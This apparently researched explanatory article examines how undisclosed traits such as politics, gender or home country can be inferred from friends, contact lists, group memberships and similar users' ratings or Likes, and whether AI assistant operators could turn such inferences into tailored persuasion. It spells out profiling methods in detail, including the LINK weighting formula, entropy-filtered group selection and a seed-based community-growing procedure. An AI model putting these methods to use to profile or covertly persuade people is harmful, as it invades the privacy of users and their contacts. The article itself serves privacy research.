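# Inferring a person's traits from friends and similar users, and what it would add to persuasion by AI assistants

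## What does it mean to infer a person's traits from other people?

Attribute inference is the prediction of a trait that a person has not disclosed, such as a home town or a political leaning, from other data. Some of those data are about the person directly, such as the films they have rated. Much of the rest is about other people, including friends, colleagues, and strangers who behave in similar ways. Computer scientists have mostly studied attribute inference as a threat to the privacy of people on social networks. AI assistants are a second setting for it, because the company behind an assistant may hold data on many people and the assistant talks to each of them.

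Suppose a new user lets an assistant read their phone's address book and then asks for help with a recipe. Eight of the user's contacts also use the assistant. The operator (the company that runs the assistant and controls the data it can use) knows from their conversations that six of them support one party and two support its rival. The operator can now guess the new user's politics, even though the user has said nothing about them. Whether the guess is accurate and whether the assistant could use it to change the user's mind are separate questions. Address books do reach such companies. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revised its privacy policy to introduce optional contact syncing, with the stated purpose of helping users find friends on its services.

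### Why linked people are alike

The contacts carry information about the user only because of homophily, the tendency of linked people to share traits more often than chance would predict. The classic review, *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), covers research going back to studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s. Homophily appears in marriage, friendship, work and who is seen together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divide people's networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one national survey cited in the review, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected if people chose confidants at random.

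The definition includes the words "than chance would produce" because group sizes alone can make friends alike. In a town where 80% of people back one party, its supporters would have mostly like-minded friends even if a lottery assigned the friendships. A newcomer's friends would then reveal nothing about the newcomer beyond what the town's election results already show. Group size can also hide a preference for similar people. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2024) describes a member of a minority who strongly prefers similar company but still has mostly majority friends, because there are so few similar people to meet. Simply counting this person's friends would lead to the wrong inference. It is more informative to compare the mix of a person's friends with the mix of the pool they came from.

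Two processes produce that difference. People may prefer similar company, which sociologists call choice homophily. Or they may have no such preference but make friends in a school, workplace or neighbourhood that has already brought similar people together, which is called induced homophily. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, give the example of high school teachers, who are disproportionately women, and investment bankers, who are disproportionately men. In both professions, most friendships at work will be between people of the same sex even if nobody cares about the sex of their friends. According to McPherson and colleagues, schools, workplaces and voluntary organisations supply the great majority of ties outside the family.

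Separating the two is hard because people partly choose the settings that later limit their choices. Kossinets and Watts studied the e-mail and course registrations of 30,396 students, faculty and staff at a large American university over an academic year. Very similar pairs were more likely than average to start writing to each other. But many new ties also formed through shared activities and between friends of friends, and people in those circles were already fairly similar. Kossinets and Watts conclude that even a modest preference for similar people can, over many rounds of forming ties, produce a striking pattern of similarity.

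Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, analysed the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. Among people of below-median socioeconomic status, the share of friends with above-median status was 22.4% lower than the share of such people in the population. They estimated that about half of the gap in such friendships between the lower and upper halves came from who was present in people's schools, workplaces and other groups, and the other half from who befriended whom inside them. The second half doesn't measure preference alone. Teaching pupils in separate tracks would also limit friendships between classes within a school, and lower-status members of religious groups showed much less of this bias inside those groups than in the rest of their lives.

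A third possibility is that friends grow alike by influencing each other. This effect seems weaker, at least for the traits that researchers have followed over time. Jackson, Nei and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily*, found little sign of it among university students for risk preferences, altruism or study habits. They also found weaker homophily on these changeable traits than on gender and ethnicity, which is a reason for caution about inferring attitudes from a contact list. Adults tend to associate with people who share their political orientation, but McPherson and colleagues thought it unclear whether politics itself brings them together or whether other traits that go with political belief do.

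This affects how much the operator can infer when six of a user's eight contacts support the same party. Suppose the two parties are equally popular and each contact independently has a 60% chance of sharing the user's party. Each contact who supports a party then multiplies the odds that the user supports it by 1.5, and each contact who supports the other party divides them by 1.5. The two opponents cancel out two of the six supporters, so the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%.

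Suppose instead that all eight are colleagues from one workplace where nobody picks friends by politics. The contacts are then evidence only of how the workplace leans. If every possible political split was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%. Data on eighty more colleagues would give a more precise estimate of the workplace's true figure but could not raise the guess about the user above that figure. An operator that already knew where the user worked and how the staff there voted would learn nothing from the contacts.

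### Terms and measures

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, define attribute inference using a person with three attributes, two public and one private. The attacker tries to work out the private one from the public ones and from anything related to them, such as a social network or a trained model. Their survey distinguishes this from three attacks with similar names. Membership inference is meant to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, property inference to uncover facts about the training data as a whole, and model inversion to reconstruct the data. Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, also distinguish attribute disclosure from identity disclosure, which means finding out who an anonymous record belongs to. The opening case involves attribute disclosure, because the operator knows who the user is but not the user's politics.

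A prediction about a person can use data from social neighbours or similar users. Social neighbours have a direct link to the person, such as being a friend or a saved contact, while similar users have no link and only behave similarly. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, illustrate the first with a student most of whose friends major in computer science at the same university, and the second with someone whose taste in apps, books and music matches that of users from China. *RAID* (2025), a paper on defending recommender systems, describes a simple version of the similar-user case, in which a classifier learns from the film ratings of people whose gender is known and then predicts someone else's gender from their ratings.

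The table applies the main terms to 1,000 imaginary new users, 300 of whom support a certain party.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Predicting an undisclosed trait from other available data | Six of a user's eight contacts support the party, so the operator predicts that the user does |
| Social neighbour | A person directly linked to the target | Eight saved contacts are eight social neighbours |
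| Similar user | An unlinked person whose behaviour resembles the target's | 500 strangers gave the same 20 films much the same ratings as the target |
| Baseline | Accuracy without the network data, usually from guessing the commonest value for everyone | Guessing "not a supporter" every time is right for 700 of 1,000 users, or 70% |
| Coverage | The share of targets for whom the method makes a prediction | The method needs contacts, and 800 users have some: 80% |
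| Precision | The share of positive predictions that are right | The method labels 200 users as supporters, 150 of them correctly: 75% |
| Recall | The share of true cases that the method finds | It finds 150 of the 300 supporters: 50% |

None of these figures is enough on its own to judge a method. The baseline guess in the table, for example, is right 70% of the time but never identifies a supporter. Coverage is the easiest figure to overlook. Gong and Liu's attack, which combined friends with behaviour, tried to name a city where each test user had lived and was right for 57% of them. Its accuracy rose above 92% when it made predictions only for the half about whom it was most confident.

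The baseline depends heavily on the trait. Averaged over college majors, employers and cities, the same attack's precision was 36 percentage points higher than that of guessing the most common values, a relative gain of 526%. This implies a baseline of roughly 7% and a precision of roughly 43% for the attack. The baseline is bound to be low when there are dozens of possible cities, but it is 50% for two parties of equal size, so even a perfect method could only double it.

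### Who can see what

Gong and Liu count almost anyone interested in a person's traits as a possible attacker, including criminals, surveillance agencies, advertisers and the social network's own provider. These parties are in quite different positions to persuade someone.

An outsider has only what people make public, which may not be much. Gong and Liu used data from public pages of Google+, Google's former social network, where about 8% of 1.1 million users listed one of the 70 most common cities and 3.1% listed one of the 78 most common employers. An outsider can still learn more than a cautious user might expect, because a friendship is visible if either friend's list is public. But an outsider could not make the inference in the opening case, which depends on a private address book and private conversations.

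The operator already has both, without needing an attack. The Facebook study gives an idea of the difference in scale, because Chetty and colleagues had access to the company's own data and could work with a sample equal to 82% of Americans aged 25 to 44. An assistant's operator also has the user's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the current topic, past chats and memory (details the assistant keeps between conversations) can all shape which advertisements a user sees.

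A client, such as an advertiser, pays the operator for access to an audience but learns very little about the people in it. OpenAI states in its help pages that advertisers receive total views and clicks but have no access to chats, memories or personal details. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers also cannot see which queries OpenAI's system matches to their ads. However, advertisers could upload e-mail addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs for OpenAI to match with its users in tests by the news site 404 Media, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told 404 Media that advertisers can target the people on such a list only if at least 25,000 users match, and that they cannot see who matched.

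So a client can reach people who share a trait without learning who they are, as long as the operator or whoever compiled the list has inferred the trait. Rules that keep personal data from clients protect users' privacy against those clients, but they do not prevent a client from paying for influence based on an inferred trait.

### Four conditions for persuasion

For the address book to end in a changed mind, four things have to be true.

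1. The system has other people's data. The operator must hold the contacts' views, or the behaviour of similar users, in a form that it can connect to this user and that the assistant can draw on when it writes a reply.
2. Those data predict the trait, and do so better than the baseline.
3. They add to what the user's own words reveal. This is a demanding test for an assistant, because people tell it so much. *GraphProfiler* (2026) is a system that infers up to eight traits, among them age, income and occupation, from nothing but a person's own posts and comments. If the user's third message gives the politics away, the contacts are redundant.
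4. Tailoring to the trait changes minds more than a good general message does. Tailoring means changing the content or style of a message to fit what the sender believes about its recipient.

One condition can be met without the next. For example, a user's contacts might predict the user's party almost perfectly, but an argument written for that party's supporters might persuade the user no better than a clear argument written for everyone.

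Research on attribute inference attacks mostly tests the second condition and assumes the first. The formal definition in Beigi and Liu's survey stipulates that the attacker has information on each target's friends and behaviour. Researchers hide a trait they know, run the attack and count how often it recovers the trait. Recent work has the same aim. *Taipan* (2026), for instance, uses homophily and links between traits to recover several hidden attributes at once.

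There is some indirect evidence on the third condition. Gong and Liu's combined attack had about twice the precision of their best attack without friendship links, so the links clearly added information beyond the target's own app, book and film reviews. But a list of reviews is a much poorer source than a conversation, and information from friends adds less when the user has already said a lot.

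Papers in this literature tend to cite the fourth condition as a reason for concern. Wu and colleagues write that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used attribute inference for targeted advertising, "affecting the US presidential election". Establishing that effect would take an experiment that gives some people the tailored message and others a good general one, then measures what both groups believe. An accuracy figure for the inference could not establish it.

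## How are hidden traits inferred from friends?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how steeply a guess from friends' traits depends on the strength of homophily. Suppose 30% of the people in a network have a trait, everyone has the same number of friends, and four of a target's five friends have the trait.

Suppose also that half of the friends of people with the trait (the holders) have it too. In a network of 1,000 people with ten friends each, the 300 holders' friend lists contain 3,000 names, of which 1,500 are non-holders. Each of those 1,500 friendships also puts a holder on a non-holder's list. The 700 non-holders' lists contain 7,000 names, so 21.4% of non-holders' friends have the trait. A friend with the trait is therefore 50/21.4, or 2.33, times as likely on a holder's list as on a non-holder's, and a friend without it is 50/78.6,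 or 0.64, times as likely. The odds that a person has the trait start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.33 for each of four friends with the trait and by 0.64 for one friend without it gives odds of about 8.1, or a probability of 89%.

If only 35% of holders' friends have the trait, the figure for non-holders is 27.9% and the two multipliers become 1.26 and 0.90. With the same five friends, the probability that the target has the trait is about 49%. That is well above the base rate of 30%, but the target is now slightly more likely to lack the trait than to have it. Both calculations, like the earlier one about the eight contacts, treat the friends as independent evidence.

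### Votes among friends

The simplest attack skips this calculation and takes a vote among the target's friends. In *To join or not to join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) assumed a network in which everyone's friendships are visible, but some people publish a trait and others hide it. Their friend majority vote predicts the most common value among the target's friends who publish the trait. In the example above, it would predict "yes", with 80% of the vote, regardless of how strong the homophily is.

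Collective classification extends the vote to friends who hide the trait. It first gives every private profile a provisional label based on that person's public friends. It then takes the vote again, counting the provisional labels as well, and repeats this to refine them. This can improve predictions for people with few public friends, because it draws on information from further away in the network. However, an early wrong label counts as evidence in the next round.

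Zheleva and Getoor tested both methods by hiding each profile with a probability of 50% and averaging the results over five trials. For a sample of 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, the task was to infer each hidden user's home country from 55 possibilities. Another sample held all 1,598 first-year students on Facebook at a small college. Of these, 965 stated their political views, which the researchers sorted into six categories.

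Neither method did much better than always guessing the most common answer. For country on Flickr, that guess was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the majority vote and 28.6% for collective classification. For politics on Facebook, the baseline was 56.5%, compared with 57.6% for the majority vote and 56.3% for collective classification.

On Flickr, only 23.5% of links joined people from the same country, and Americans were so common in people's friend lists that the vote put most users in the United States. Lack of data does not explain this result, since users had 142 links each on average, about half of them to people whose country was visible. Having so many visible labels is also a likely reason why adding provisional ones changed so little.

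On Facebook there was hardly any political homophily. Friends had the same political label in 40.3% of cases, compared with about 38.4% for two students picked at random, given how many chose each label. Friends had the same gender in 49.9% of cases, compared with 50% for random pairs. The common belief that friends vote alike was nearly useless among these students, more than half of whom called themselves liberal, though it may be true of the country as a whole.

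### Treating each possible friend as a clue

A third attack in the same study, called LINK, did much better without any extra data. It represents each user as a list with one entry for every person in the network, which is 1 if the user is linked to that person and 0 if not. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the public profiles to predict a trait from these entries, and applies the classifier to the private profiles.

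Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, write out what this amounts to when the classifier is a logistic regression. Each person v in the network receives a weight for each value of the trait, and the score of a target u is the sum over u's friends:

score(u has the trait) = Σ w(v), for every friend v of u

The weight w(v) is large when many of v's known friends have the trait. A simpler variant, which uses the naive Bayes method, makes this explicit. If the trait splits the population evenly, the weight is approximately

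w(v) = log [(v's friends known to have the trait + 1) / (v's friends known to lack it + 1)]

If someone has 39 friends known to be female and nine known to be male, being linked to that person multiplies the odds that a target is female by (39 + 1)/(9 + 1), or 4. The formula doesn't include the person's own gender. LINK relies on the traits of a friend's other friends, so it can use a friend's connections even if that friend has disclosed nothing.

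On Flickr, LINK predicted the right country for 56.5% of users, twice the baseline. One plausible reason is that a few contacts can reveal a lot about a user's country even when most reveal little. For example, someone may have 100 American contacts but also follow two photographers whose other followers are nearly all Dutch. LINK can give those two contacts heavy weights, whereas a majority vote counts them as two votes out of 102.

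| Attack | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Politics (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Friend majority vote | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Collective classification | 28.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% |
| LINK | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Group memberships, all users | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| Group memberships, about half of users | 83.6% | 77.2% | 46.6% |

LINK also did poorly at predicting political views. Its accuracy of 58.1% was not significantly different from that of the other friend-based attacks, and it reached 61.8% when the researchers simplified the task to telling liberals from everyone else. Even after the Flickr result, Zheleva and Getoor were not very worried about friendship links, because an attacker using LINK would still be wrong almost half the time. That may be reassuring when the attacker has a single target, but it is less so when an advertiser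 or an operator makes the inferences, since they can profit from being right about many more people than before while being wrong about plenty of others.

Group memberships revealed more about users than friendships did. The group attack works like LINK, but with one entry for each group a user might join instead of each person they might befriend. With every group included, it inferred the right country for 63.5% of Flickr users.

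Many groups are useless for this purpose, so the researchers also tried keeping only the informative ones. They measured how mixed a group was by its entropy, which is zero when all members with a known country come from the same one and rises as the mix becomes more even. A group with 90% of its members from one country and 10% from another has an entropy of 0.47, just below their cut-off of 0.5. Some of the groups that passed had obvious names, such as "Beautiful NC". A less obvious one, "::PONX::", turned out to be named after a Mexican magazine, and it helped to place a user who claimed to be from all over the world.

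Using only such groups, and requiring a minimum share of public profiles in each, raised accuracy to 83.6% but reduced coverage to the 51% of private profiles that belonged to a selected group. If an attacker guessed the most common country for the other 49%, and it was as common among them as in the whole sample, overall accuracy would be about 56%, lower than the 63.5% from using every group. But the selection gives the attacker a set of people whose country they can infer with fair confidence. The attack stopped working when private users stayed out of groups dominated by one country.

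The group attack was 45.2% accurate on politics, which was worse than the baseline. The "groups" in the Facebook data were shared favourite books, music and films, so they were closer to evidence from similar users than to evidence from friends. Zheleva and Getoor suggest that first-year students' tastes may have little to do with their politics, and that there may have been too few groups to learn from. They also doubt that political views were a well-defined trait to predict, citing research that most Americans are neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative.

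LINK is simple enough to run on a very large network. In *Node Attribute Prediction on Multilayer Networks with Weighted and Directed Edges* (2023), Zhang, Altenburger and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, applied the naive Bayes version to more than 100 million Facebook users. They linked users who had commented on each other's content during one week in July 2022, and predicted who would click on a retail advertisement. Every version beat a random classifier, and including who commented on whom, and how often, improved the predictions. However, clicking on an advertisement is quite different from holding a political opinion or a belief about a product.

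### Monophily, or why friends of friends can reveal more

LINK used Facebook friendships to raise the accuracy of inferring gender from 50% to 68.6%, even though the majority vote failed and friends were no more likely than chance to be of the same gender. *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2017) explained how this is possible, using September 2005 data on Facebook friendships at 97 co-educational American colleges.

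They first measured homophily with a standard index. For women it is

h = (women's friendships with women) / (all of women's friendships)

where a friendship between two women counts once for each of them. Without homophily, h equals women's share of the population. Across the 97 colleges the index stayed close to each gender's share.

Their main example is Amherst College, with 1,015 women and 1,017 men in the data. Its index was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, meaning that women made up 55% of women's friends and 49% of men's. Both values were above an even split by a statistically significant margin, but this gender homophily was nearly useless for prediction. Each female friend multiplies the odds that a student is a woman by only 1.12, so a student with six female and four male friends would have about a 55% chance of being a woman. Altenburger and Ugander make the general point that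 significant homophily need not be predictive. A difference is significant if chance would not readily produce it, and with tens of thousands of friendships even a very small difference will be significant.

Their later paper, *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (2018), gives a contrasting case in its supplement. In a network of 1,222 political blogs, the index was 0.90 for liberal blogs and 0.91 for conservative ones. A single link to a liberal blog in this network multiplies the odds that a blog is liberal by ten. This kind of inference is easier for blogs that exist to argue about politics than for first-year students.

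Gender was predictable at the colleges because some students, whatever their own gender, had many more female friends than chance would explain, and others had many more male friends. The researchers called this monophily, "love of one". Ugander said in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that friends of friends reveal hidden online traits* that men may have no clear preference on average, while some men strongly prefer male friends and others strongly prefer female ones.

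An extreme case shows how this can reveal a person's gender. Suppose that half the students at a college, of both genders, have friends who are 80% women, and the other half have friends who are 80% men. On average, half of women's friends are women, and so are half of men's. There is no homophily, so a vote among a student's friends doesn't help predict the student's gender. But any friend of a student from the first half has an 80% chance of being a woman. If a target has three friends from the first half and one from the second, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds that the target is a woman are 4 × 4 × 4 / 4, or 16 to 1.

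Real preferences are less extreme. Altenburger and Ugander defined a monophily index φ, which is zero when all people of one gender have the same underlying preference. It enters the variance of the number of same-gender friends among people with d friends:

variance = d × h × (1 − h) × [1 + (d − 1) × φ]

At Amherst, φ was 0.04 for both genders, which means that students' preferences typically differ from the average by about ten percentage points. For a student with 75 friends, close to the average across the colleges, the term in square brackets is about 4, so the variance in the number of same-gender friends is about four times what it would be if everyone had the same preference. This excess variation was statistically significant at all 97 colleges. A friend whose own friends are 60% women multiplies the odds that a student is a woman by only 1.5, but a student has dozens of friends,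 and the evidence from all of them can be combined.

The researchers then hid some students' genders and compared methods that use direct friends with methods that use friends of friends. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked women above men. A majority vote among direct friends did little better than chance, while LINK and a majority vote among friends of friends did much better. Across colleges, the vote among direct friends worked better where homophily was higher, and the vote among friends of friends worked better where monophily was higher. In simulated networks with monophily but no homophily, direct friends had no predictive power, but methods using friends of friends still worked well.

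The advantage of using friends of friends depends partly on how performance is measured. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, friends of friends gave the better ranking of students, but direct friends gave higher accuracy when every method had to separate men from women at a fixed cut-off. Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2021), in *The paradox of second-order homophily in networks*, proved that in a network of red and blue nodes, the red friends of red nodes have on average a higher share of red friends than the red friends of blue nodes do. This holds with very few assumptions about the network, so such a gap is not in itself evidence of unusual preferences. Altenburger and Ugander's test avoids this problem by comparing the observed variation with the variation expected by chance.

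Because of monophily, people cannot judge their privacy risk by looking at their own friend lists. A list evenly split between genders may still contain people whose other friends are nearly all of one gender. The 2018 supplement includes an American survey that let pupils name no more than five male and five female friends. This suppressed homophily in the pupils' answers but did not limit how many girls or boys could name the same pupil, and LINK could still predict gender from who had named whom.

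### Finding communities

Other attacks look for clusters in the network. For *You Are Who You Know* (2010), Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues collected the Facebook friendships of students at Rice University in Texas in May 2008, and took their majors, dormitories and years of entry from university directories. They also gathered 63,731 profiles from Facebook's New Orleans network, with details that users had entered themselves.

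The first step was to divide how often linked people shared a trait by how often they would have shared it if traits were assigned at random. In New Orleans, friends shared a high school 53 times as often as they would by chance, a home town 2.87 times as often, and political views only 1.86 times as often.

These ratios exaggerate the real gap between schools and politics because their maximum values differ. With two equally popular parties, the ratio can't exceed 2. It can reach 53 for high schools because two random residents very rarely attended the same one. The share of friends who have the trait in common matters more to an attacker than the ratio does.

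Among Rice's undergraduates, year of entry was easy to infer from friends and major was impossible, even though friends shared a major 2.33 times as often as expected by chance and a year of entry only 1.97 times as often. Mislove and colleagues also reported modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Together, these ratios and modularity imply the approximate shares below.

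| Trait of Rice undergraduates | Ratio to chance | Modularity | Share of friendships within the same group | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential college | 4.49 | 0.384 | about 49% | about 11% |
| Year of entry | 1.97 | 0.259 | about 53% | about 27% |
| Major | 2.33 | 0.055 | about 10% | about 4% |

About half of a student's friends lived in the same residential college, and about half had arrived in the same year, but only one in ten had the same major. Students who share a major are slightly more likely to be friends, but they don't form a cluster that an algorithm could find.

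The inference method starts with a few people known to share a trait, the seed users, and grows a community around them:

1. Put the seed users in a group.
2. Score the group by the share of its members' links that stay inside it, minus the share that would stay inside if links fell at random.
3. Add whichever outsider raises the score most.
4. Repeat until no addition raises the score, then predict that everyone added has the trait.

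Step 2 has to subtract the chance share because otherwise a group would score higher simply by getting bigger, and the entire network would score highest. Three older algorithms that lacked this correction often labelled nearly everyone as belonging to the same year.

Given 20% of the students in a residential college, the new method found over 80% of the rest, and more than 95% of the students it named lived there. It also performed well for year of entry when given 20% to 30% of a class, and did best for students in their first two years. Its precision for major was extremely low. Among graduate students, however, department was easy to infer but year was not.

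Mislove and colleagues attribute these results to how Rice organises students' time. It assigns undergraduates at random to residential colleges, where they eat, live and socialise until they graduate. New students attend an orientation week together, mostly share rooms with others from their year and take many of the same courses. Undergraduates often don't choose a major until the end of their second year, and study a wide range of subjects. Graduate students instead join one department from the start and mix with people at every stage of their degrees.

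Students were assigned to colleges at random, not grouped by any prior similarity, so the clusters are a clear case of induced homophily. The method is best at recovering the setting in which people met. That setting can be worth knowing, because a school or workplace is often correlated with other traits, but recovering it is different from detecting an opinion that friends happen to share.

Traits were harder to infer in the New Orleans network. The researchers formed 7,203 groups of at least 15 people who listed the same detail, from schools to favourite films. Only 92 of these groups, just over 1%, were clustered tightly enough to be good candidates. Starting from a quarter of the members of each of those 92 groups, the method found about 75% of the others, but only 35% of the people it picked out were confirmed members. The true precision was probably higher, since the researchers counted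 anyone who had left the relevant part of their profile blank as an error. These results cover only the most promising 1% of groups, and most of the details that people put on their profiles were not visibly reflected in the network.

The paper's headline claim, that details from 20% of users often reveal the rest with over 80% accuracy, also needs careful reading. It rests partly on an experiment that divided the whole university into communities and scored how well they matched the true groups, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the method placed 80% of students correctly.

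### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks, the dominant approach in recent research, generalise the vote among friends. Label propagation, a method between the two, spreads known traits from person to person along links in repeated rounds. *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation* (Wang and Leskovec, 2020) explains that label propagation passes on the trait itself, while a graph neural network passes on people's other features and transforms them along the way. *A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms* (Jia and Benson, 2021) shows that label propagation and a simplified graph neural network both follow from one statistical model, in which traits correlate within each person and between linked people.

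A typical network of this kind starts with a list of numbers describing each person's profile. The first layer combines each person's list with a summary of their friends' lists, such as the average, using weights that the network learns from people whose trait is known. The second layer does the same with the updated lists, which already contain information about friends, so each person's list now also reflects friends of friends. A final step converts each list into a prediction.

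This lets one trait help predict another. For example, friends' ages and home towns might help predict a target's occupation even if none of the friends discloses their own. Ali, Shakeel and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Attributes of Nodes Using Network Structure*, used that idea in a simpler method. It summarises all the known traits of a person's friends and more distant contacts, and weights each trait by how strongly it is associated with the hidden trait among linked people.

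However, averaging over friends makes linked people look alike to the model, so it tends to predict the same trait for them. This makes predictions more accurate when there is homophily, but less accurate when there is little or none, as with gender. Lim and colleagues used a measure of homophily that runs from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete separation). Gender scored 0.046 in a Facebook network of 41,554 people and 0.000 among 1.6 million users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. Across a range of networks with little homophily, plain LINK outperformed many of the more elaborate models.

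Later work suggests that the problem was partly how researchers had set up the neural networks. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) reports that three standard designs, after careful tuning, took top positions on five of six test networks in which linked nodes tend to differ. A weak result from an older graph neural network is therefore poor evidence that a trait cannot be inferred.

The 2026 attack *Taipan* infers several hidden traits at once. The attacker trains a graph neural network on one part of the social network Pokec where the traits are visible, then applies it to a separate part where they are all hidden. On one Pokec dataset, the best of three versions of the attack got every hidden trait right for 56.7% of users, compared with 21.7% for random guessing weighted by how common each value was. About 17% of the attack's guesses about individual traits were wrong, compared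 with 42% for random guessing.

The test makes the network's contribution look larger than it is. It compares the model with guessing in proportion to frequency, which is a weaker baseline than always guessing the most common value. The model also used the targets' own non-sensitive profile details, so the whole gain can't be attributed to friendships.

Performance also fell when the attacker was trained on users from one region of Pokec and tested on users from another. The share of users with every trait correct dropped to 34.9%, against a baseline of 18.9%. Separate models for each trait, without the paper's innovations, did slightly better on that measure, at 37.4%.

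Within each network, *Taipan* succeeded most often with users who had many links and whose friends shared their traits. Bayes' rule would predict the most confident answers for these users, since they have many friends and each one is strong evidence. Users with few friends, or with friends unlike themselves, were harder to profile than the average figures suggest.

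## What do strangers who behave alike reveal?

Someone with few friends on a network may still leave a long record of likes, ratings and purchases. An attacker can treat that record much as LINK treats a friend list, with an entry for each film, page or product instead of each person. Suppose half of all users support a party, but among the 50 people who like a certain page and disclose their politics, 40 support the party. Liking that page is then evidence that a user supports the party.

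Inferring a trait from similar users requires only that the trait correlate with their behaviour. It doesn't require homophily in the strict sense, because two strangers who like the same page have no link. When the correlation exists, similar users provide a collaborative signal, meaning information about one user drawn from the behaviour or preferences of others. A company can use this signal without contact lists, for any user who has done enough on its service. But if people with a trait behave like everyone else, the company can't infer the trait from records of their behaviour, however many people the records cover.

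### From ratings to short vectors

Recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products, also depend on similar users. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes a simple kind that finds people who liked the same films as a user and recommends other films they liked. This method can miss similar users, because most people rate only a tiny share of the films available and two people with identical tastes may have rated none in common.

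Matrix factorisation gets round this by giving each user u a short list of numbers, the vector p(u), and each item i a vector q(i) of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is

r̂(u, i) = μ + b(i) + b(u) + q(i) · p(u)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(i) is how far the item's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b(u) is the same for the user's ratings. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film and Joe gives 0.3 less than the average user, so the prediction is 3.9 stars before Joe's tastes are considered. The last term accounts for those tastes by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

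The system chooses all these numbers to minimise the following sum over the ratings it already has:

Σ [r(u, i) − r̂(u, i)]² + λ [‖p(u)‖² + ‖q(i)‖² + b(u)² + b(i)²]

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large numbers, which keeps the system from reading too much into a few ratings.

Nobody tells the system what the numbers should mean. When Koren and colleagues factorised ratings from Netflix, the first number was related to age and gender, even though they had used only the ratings. Lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience were at one end of the scale, and more serious films with strong female leads were at the other.

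A small example with two dimensions and three users shows how ratings lead to a trait prediction. Suppose other people's ratings have already fixed the vectors of four films as A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1) and D = (1, −1). The ratings below are differences from what the averages predict, and the user vectors are calculated without the penalty for now.

| User | Ratings | Vector | Supports the party? |
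|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: +1, B: −1 | (1, −1) | Yes |
| 2 | A: −1, B: +1 | (−1, 1) | No |
| 3 | C: +0.2, D: +1.8 | (1, −0.8) | Undisclosed |

If user 3's vector is (x, y), their rating of film C gives x + y = 0.2 and their rating of film D gives x − y = 1.8, so x = 1 and y = −0.8. Users 1 and 3 have almost the same vector even though they haven't rated any of the same films.

To predict the trait, the operator fits a logistic regression to the vectors of users who disclose their politics. Suppose it arrives at

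P(supporter) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y))

This gives 88% for user 1, 12% for user 2 and 86% for user 3. User 3's vector also predicts a rating of +1 for film A, so the same vector can be used to recommend films and to guess politics. A recommender has therefore already computed most of what the guess requires before anyone decides to make it. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training* argues that these vectors may reveal private information, just as raw histories do.

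The penalty matters most during the cold start, when the system has little or no data from the user. If user 3 had rated only film A, at +1, a penalty with λ = 1 would give them the vector (0.5, 0), and the probability that user 3 is a supporter would be just 62%.

### Facebook likes and film ratings

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) applied a closely related method to data from 58,466 American volunteers. The volunteers had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles, test results and Likes (the pages and other content they had publicly endorsed). The researchers built a table of users against 55,814 Likes and used singular value decomposition to reduce each user's row to 100 numbers, or 30 for traits with few known cases. They fitted regressions to predict each trait from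 these numbers and tested them on users left out of the fitting.

| Trait | AUC | Make-up of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 0.95 | 14% African American, 73% Caucasian |
| Gender | 0.93 | 62% female |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | 4.3% gay |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% liberal, 35% conservative |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | 2.4% gay |
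| Parents together until the user was 21 | 0.60 | 56% together |

The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is easy to mistake for accuracy. The paper's abstract states that the model distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", where each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man. The model scored the gay man higher in 88% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

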